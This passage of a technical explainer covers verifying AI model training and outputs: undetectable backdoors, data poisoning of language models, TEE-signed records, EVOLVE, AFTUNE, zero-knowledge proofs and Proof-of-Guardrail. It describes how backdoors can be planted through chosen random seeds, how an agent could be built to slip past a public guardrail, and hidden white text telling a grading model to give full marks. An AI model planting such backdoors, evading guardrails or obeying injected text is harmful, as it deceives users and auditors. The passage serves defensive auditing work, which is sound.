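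The second result is stronger but applies to fewer models. It covers models trained with Random Fourier Features, a method that passes the input through many randomly chosen waves and trains only the last step. Even a bank that has the full weights and the training data has no efficient way to distinguish a backdoored model of this kind from a clean one. The proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which roughly means that nobody can efficiently find a faint wave pattern hidden in random-looking points. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for simple networks with one hidden layer, assuming the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a few related variables among many unrelated ones.

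In the second construction, the trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm but chooses the random numbers. Every hash in the lender's provenance record could therefore match even though the model contained a backdoor. The lender can avoid this by supplying the random numbers, by requiring proof that the trainer drew them honestly, or by having several independent servers generate them together. With a system like PAL\*M, the lender could approve a program that draws the random seed inside the TEE and includes it in the record. A seed that the trainer passes in as a setting would not be safe, even if the record contained its hash.

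Neither result means that every backdoor is undetectable, and the second covers much simpler models than a language model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives defenders a more hopeful result against attackers who can only poison data. If an attacker teaches the model a trigger rule purely through the labels on training examples, the training procedure must be able to learn that rule from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and reconstruct the rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this.

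The defender in Kaneko's proof needs access to the weights and to inputs already known to contain or lack the trigger. A company that doesn't know what the trigger looks like won't have such inputs. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who choose the random numbers, edit the weights directly or optimise the poisoned inputs.

A provenance record complements Kaneko's result. Recording the code, the seed and the weights makes two of the excluded attacks much harder, so a dishonest outsider has to attack mainly through the data. If the company later collects enough examples of the backdoor in action, it has a better chance of working out the trigger.

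### What the record is still good for

Suppose a company learns that someone poisoned a public collection of code two years ago. If it has provenance records, it can search for the collection's hash and list every model trained on it, including models fine-tuned from those, rather than rely on the memory of engineers who may have left. The search works best if the company recorded a hash for each source, because one hash for a combined dataset doesn't show what went into it. The company should also keep the data itself, because it can't find the poisoned examples from a hash.

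Records also help narrow an investigation. If a model misclassifies certain images and the dataset hash in its training record matches the hash taken when the dataset was reviewed, investigators can concentrate on what happened before the review. If the hashes differ, they can check who had write access to the dataset between the review and the training run.

A signed record also makes it harder to deny responsibility. A contractor who used fewer training steps than agreed can't produce a record that matches the agreed settings, and a data supplier who signed a poisoned dataset can't later claim to have delivered a different one. The signature identifies which supplier to question, but it doesn't prove guilt, because the supplier may not have known the data was poisoned.

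### Training across thousands of GPUs

PAL\*M's tests used one GPU, and training a large language model may take thousands. The multiset hash itself is easy to split across servers. In the toy example, one server could read the first two records and get 75, while another reads the third and gets 91. Adding the two modulo 101 gives 65, as before. The computing time is also manageable. At 2.4 milliseconds per record, hashing a billion records would take one processor core 28 days, or a thousand cores about 40 minutes.

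Chantasantitam and colleagues leave the rest of the problem to future work. A cluster of 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each would produce 1,000 processor quotes and 8,000 GPU reports for every check. The servers also exchange partial results at every step, so a single compromised server could corrupt the weights on all the others even though the other servers' reports remained accurate. A complete record would have to show that each server exchanged data only with other attested servers, and that the connections protected the data in transit.

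Ge and colleagues say that only the newest platforms, such as NVIDIA's B200, fully support TEEs across processors and several GPUs. Encrypted bounce buffers slow training considerably on the H100 and H200. Spoczynski and co-authors add that the job schedulers on older supercomputers often can't provide the detailed monitoring that attestation needs.

Long runs are also usually interrupted. When a server fails, the cluster usually goes back to a saved copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and repeats some of the work. It may then read some records twice, which PAL\*M's hash doesn't allow for. Each checkpoint would need its own entry in the chain, or an attacker could alter one on disk before the cluster loads it. An auditor can't easily resolve doubts by repeating the run, because it is expensive and small rounding differences can lead to different final weights.

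Until someone solves these problems, a company training at this scale can keep a partial record. It can sign a manifest of the reviewed data, have each server check its share against the manifest as it reads, collect a quote from every server before the run, and log the hash of each checkpoint on a machine that the training team doesn't control. This would document the data and software that the company gave the cluster, but it wouldn't prove that every GPU used them as intended.

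## Proving which model produced an output

Suppose the lender now lets brokers use its loan model over the internet. A broker submits an application, receives the answer "reject", and wants evidence that the approved model made this decision. The lender can show him a signed record of the training run and an attestation report from the server's last restart, but neither includes his application or the answer.

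He has reason to ask even if nobody has broken into the server. Qu, Sun and colleagues warn in *zkGPT* that a provider could save money by serving a smaller model than it promised. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) adds other ways to cheat, such as compressing the weights more than advertised, cutting an answer short, or interfering with the random numbers that a language model uses to choose its words.

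### A signed record for each answer

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe a program inside a TEE that signs a record of every answer. They designed it for several parties who want one model to work on their private documents, but it would suit the broker too:

1. When the server starts, the program hashes the weights and signs the hash.
2. The broker sends his application with a nonce. The program hashes the application and signs that hash as well.
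3. The model produces its answer.
4. The program hashes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) together with the two earlier records and the answer. It signs the result with the nonce.
5. The broker checks the signature and the nonce, then recomputes the hashes of everything he has, which includes his own application and the answer.

In short:

record = Sign(H(system prompt, input record, model record, output), nonce)

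If someone changes the answer on its way to the broker, the hash no longer matches, and a record reused from an earlier answer has the wrong nonce.

The extra computing time is small. Hashing the weights took 58 to 65 seconds for three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, but the program does this only once. In a test with two to six parties, the records added about 6 to 11 milliseconds per party when the processor produced a new quote for each record. Duddu and He cut the added time to about half a millisecond by creating a signing key inside the TEE, attesting it once and using it for all later records. However, malware inside the virtual machine could use the same key to sign anything.

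The record also leaves out the random numbers. Unless the program refuses to answer the same nonce twice, a dishonest operator could run the model ten times on one application and return his preferred answer with a genuine record. Solberg's system derives the random numbers from the client's nonce, so the same question and nonce always give the same answer. The signed record could include the random seed for the same purpose.

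### Tampering inside the TEE after start-up

The hash of the weights in each record is taken at start-up, so like a TPM quote it misses later changes. PAL\*M's records of training runs have a similar weakness, because they depend on the measured program still behaving as it did at start-up. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely used machine-learning software, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, has had flaws that attackers can exploit while it runs.

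An attacker might exploit such a flaw by sending the server a malicious request. His code would then run inside the confidential virtual machine, where the TEE's isolation from the host doesn't stop it. He could replace some of the weights in memory, or send requests for the large model to a smaller one on the same server. He could also let the right model answer, then overwrite the result before the program signs it. The broker would receive a valid signature and the expected hash of the weights in all three cases.

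Rehashing the weights would reveal the first kind of tampering, unless the attacker had also altered the hashing program. It would not reveal the other two, because the large model's weights would still be correct.

### How EVOLVE watches the program run

Chantasantitam and colleagues, some of whom also built PAL\*M, address this with a system called EVOLVE. It provides proof of execution, which means evidence that the requested operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output. Earlier systems of this kind ran on microcontrollers and relied on hardware features that server processors don't have. EVOLVE does the job in software inside a TDX virtual machine:

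1. The developer compiles the application with EVOLVE's tool, which redirects two kinds of instruction through a monitor. One kind is a write to memory, except for writes to a function's own temporary variables. The other is an indirect call, in which the program works out which function to call while it is running.
2. The tool gives each model its own section of memory. The monitor sits in the virtual machine's firmware, next to protected areas for the input, the output and four flags.
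3. When the virtual machine starts, the TDX module measures the firmware, including the monitor. The firmware then measures the application.
4. The user requests a model and supplies an input. The monitor stores the input and marks that model as the only one allowed to write the output. If the models share a library of code, the monitor assigns the library to the chosen model for the duration of the request.
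5. As the program runs, the monitor checks where each redirected write or call comes from and where it is going. It blocks writes to the input, the flags or the monitor itself, and it blocks writes to the output by any code that does not belong to the chosen model.
6. The monitor puts the input, the output and the flags into the report data of a TDX quote.

The four flags record whether the model started, whether it finished, whether every write followed the rules, and whether every indirect call followed the rules. The user should reject the answer unless all four are 1.

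If an attacker redirects the broker's request from the large loan model to the small one, the monitor detects the unauthorised call and sets the flag for calls to 0. When the small model tries to write its answer, the monitor blocks the write and sets the flag for writes to 0. The report still has a valid signature, but the broker can see from the flags that the run failed.

The researchers used F\*, a language for writing programs with mathematical proofs, to verify the functions that make these decisions. They did not verify the rest of the monitor, and the proofs assume that the compiler works correctly.

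EVOLVE's rules treat all of the chosen model's code as trusted, so an attacker could exploit a flaw in that code to put a wrong answer in the output area with all four flags still at 1. There is also no rule about writes to the weights, so a developer would presumably have to keep them in read-only memory to stop an attacker from changing them.

### EVOLVE's overhead and language models

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE with decision trees and small neural networks on a server processor. Compared with the same TDX virtual machine without EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for the decision trees and 2.13 times as long for the neural networks. The worst case was 3.73 times as long, but these models are so fast that the largest delay was less than 2 milliseconds.

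The overhead depends on how often a program writes to memory. Each monitored write takes about half a microsecond, whatever the model. Networks that did a lot of arithmetic between writes took 1.19 to 1.31 times as long to run as they did without monitoring, while some that did little took six or seven times as long.

The average of 2.13 is therefore a poor guide to the figure for a language model. The largest model in the tests took up 29 MB, and the neural networks had at most four hidden layers. If a language model with 80 layers wrote 8,192 values one at a time after each layer, the monitor would add about a third of a second per token. A real model writes more values than that, but its code can write several at once, so the actual delay could be higher or lower.

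A more basic obstacle is that large models run on GPUs, and EVOLVE's monitor cannot observe a GPU's writes to its own memory. EVOLVE also runs applications directly on the virtual firmware, without an operating system, whereas NVIDIA's confidential-computing drivers need one. The researchers leave both problems to future work. For now, EVOLVE could protect a small loan classifier on a server's main processor but not a chatbot.

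### Rerunning a sample of requests

An auditor who has the weights can more simply rerun some requests and compare the answers. Like random checks of training steps, this finds widespread cheating more easily than rare cheating. If a provider altered only the broker's answer, an auditor who reran 2 per cent of requests would have a 98 per cent chance of missing it.

Even an honest rerun may not match the original output, because computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, and the order of additions can change the result. In FP16, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice leaves 2,048 unchanged, while adding the two 1s first gives 2,050. GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on the software and on how many requests they handle at once. The resulting rounding difference can change a word in the output, which can then change the words after it.

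TOPLOC, a system that Solberg describes, avoids this problem by approximately comparing the model's intermediate values instead of the output's words. The auditor still needs the weights, which the owner of a secret model won't share.

### AFTUNE's spot checks

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AFTUNE, a system that lets a client check a secret model. The provider runs the model on ordinary GPUs, and a TEE on the provider's own processors later repeats small parts of the work.

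1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model.
2. It divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers. When it answers a request, it saves the values that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the client.
3. The client then chooses which blocks to check.
4. The TEE loads the chosen block's weights and saved values, confirms that they match the hashes, and repeats the calculation.
5. The client learns whether the results agree but never receives the weights.

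The provider has to send the hashes before it knows which block the client will check. If a 32-layer model is divided into eight blocks, checking one at random should catch a provider who replaced the whole model, but has only a one-in-eight chance of catching a provider who changed a single block.

AFTUNE can also check fine-tuning, where each block covers several training steps as well as several layers. If tampering affects 100 of 1,000 blocks, a client who checks 10 has about a 65 per cent chance of finding it. Clients can improve their chances if they know what kind of tampering to look for. In one configuration, if the provider secretly replaces 10 per cent of the training examples, checking 20 per cent of all blocks would detect this about 36 per cent of the time, while checking only 10 per cent of the blocks that read the data would detect it about 98 per cent of the time. These checks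 can detect changes the provider makes to the client's dataset, but not poisoned data that was already in it.

Keeping the evidence added 11 to 36 per cent to the fine-tuning time of two language models with 8 and 14 billion weights. Checking the work is slower than doing it. Fine-tuning the smaller model on 2,048 examples took 63 seconds on the GPU without AFTUNE, while rechecking a single block of that work in the TEE took 21 to 76 seconds. The provider also had to store 131 to 201 GB of evidence for those 2,048 examples.

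Rounding is also a problem when checking answers, because the TEE has to accept small differences between its results and the GPU's. Jin and colleagues found that in the bfloat16 format, these rounding differences could be as large as a deliberate change that alters the model's answer. A provider would have little time to calculate such a change during a live request, but the researchers do not count this as a security guarantee. They recommend checking answers with at least 32-bit numbers, which take up twice as much memory as bfloat16.

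### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which plays the same role as a hash, and then proves that those weights produce a given answer from a given question. Nobody has to trust a processor, so a stolen attestation key does not help a forger.

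Such proofs have been extremely slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a comparison in which proving the training of a logistic regression, one of the simplest models, took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training itself. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a language model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days, because each token would need its own proof.

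The best systems are now much faster. Solberg's Sable proved Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and cost about 6.4 cents at public prices. Before Sable appeared, Bicakci's *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights.

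Sable avoids rounding differences by replacing the model's floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. The proof therefore applies to a slightly different model, which the provider has to serve from the start. The original and whole-number versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token 86.3 per cent of the time. On two standard tests, the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

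Sable is also not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, whose weights anyone can download. The proof for the 4,096 tokens is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, so it suits an auditor better than someone using a phone.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion. It processes passages of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. A batch takes nearly four minutes, an average of about 9 seconds per passage. By default, each proof checks only the one token that follows the passage. An optional setting checks every token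 of a stored answer, but less strictly. FlashProve does not check the random choice of words, and it would accept an answer that the provider had cut short.

Proving speed still varies widely between systems. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times of 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model and 526 seconds for a larger one, with 16 tokens of context on 32 processor threads. For training, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 16 to 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers on a 512-token challenge, for models with up to 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. A full training run involves far more than 512 tokens, so these figures do not show that proving a whole run is practical.

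A faster kind of proof checks only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the model's intermediate values and then reveals those along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, while an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove the whole calculation. But each proof contains some of the model's weights, so the method is unsuitable for most secret models.

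| Approach | What the user has to trust | Reported cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | The TEE and all the software inside it | Up to about 11 ms per party | Software that an attacker takes over after start-up |
| EVOLVE | The TEE, the monitor and the compiler | 1.07 to 2.13 times as long on average, for small models | Does not cover GPUs |
| Rerunning a sample | The auditor who holds the weights | The cost of repeating the requests | Rare tampering |
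| AFTUNE | The provider's TEE | 11–36% more time to fine-tune a language model | Tampering outside the sample |
| Sable | The cryptography | 41 to 50 times the computing time | Leaks secret weights over many proofs |
| FlashProve | The cryptography | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token passage | Checks one token by default |

The lender can combine two of these approaches by signing a record for every decision and having an auditor rerun a sample, plus any decision that a broker disputes. Because the lender owns its model, it can choose an auditor it trusts with the weights. The first three approaches that use a TEE remain exposed to forged reports, so the advice on patch levels and known machines applies to them too.

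### Proof-of-Guardrail and unsafe answers

Users of an online agent normally have to trust the developer's claim that it has a guardrail to block harmful questions and answers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a particular guardrail ran, while the developer keeps the agent secret.

The developer puts a public program containing the guardrail in a TEE, which measures it. The program then loads the secret agent, passes every question and answer through the guardrail, and requests a signed report containing a hash of the question and answer. Anyone can compare the measurement with the public code. The researchers tested the system with the agent OpenClaw on Amazon's TEE, Nitro Enclaves. The system detected every attempt to alter the guardrail's code, the report or the answer. Generating answers and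 running the guardrail took 25 to 38 per cent longer than on an ordinary server, and producing the report added a tenth of a second.

The guardrail itself performed much less well. Meta's Llama Guard 3, one of those tested, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content in a set of chatbot conversations, and 41 per cent of what it flagged was safe. An unsafe answer it missed would still come with a valid proof. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. The researchers give the example of a financial news agent that shows users a genuine proof along with misleading advice. They warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

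In the tests, Llama Guard ran on an outside service that the program contacted over the internet. The report could therefore show that the program sent its request to that service, but not which model the service used to reply.

The lender's signed records would also fail to reveal a backdoor in the loan model, because they would correctly show that the approved model produced each fraudulent approval.

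### Verifying a model whose weights are secret

The broker can't hash weights he isn't allowed to see, so the hash in his record is useful only if he has another to compare it with. Duddu and He assume that the owner of any private input, such as a secret system prompt, publishes a commitment to it in advance. If the lender does the same for its weights, the broker can confirm that his decision came from the version the lender committed to. Two brokers can also compare records to see whether the lender used the same model for both.

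The lender should publish a separate hash for each compressed version of the model it serves, and announce a new hash before it updates the model. Short secrets, such as a brief system prompt, need more care because someone could guess them by hashing likely versions until one matched. Adding a long random value to the prompt before hashing it prevents this.

A published hash is more useful if an independent auditor has tested that version of the model. The auditor can run the tests inside a TEE, so the lender doesn't have to hand over the weights. The auditor can then publish the results with the hash. If a broker's record contains the same hash, he knows the results apply to the model that judged his application.

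Bicakci applies similar ideas to a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant proposals. The agency has good reason to keep the model and its scoring rules secret, because applicants could otherwise write their proposals to suit them. But an appeal board needs to know that the agency used the declared model and rules. For each proposal, the TEE signs a record that identifies the model, the scoring rules, the time and the result.

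The record also contains two hashes of the proposal, one of the file the applicant submitted and one of the text the model read. The texts can differ because the agency removes hidden content, such as white text that instructs the model to give full marks. This happens outside the TEE, so an employee could also remove a legitimate paragraph. The board can use both hashes and a log of what the agency removed to repeat the removal and check whether the model read the whole proposal.

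A lender could keep the same kind of record for appeals. If a rejected applicant complained that the model never received her second income, the record would show whether that part of her application reached it. The board would still have to test the model or have a person review the case to determine whether the model gave her income the right weight.
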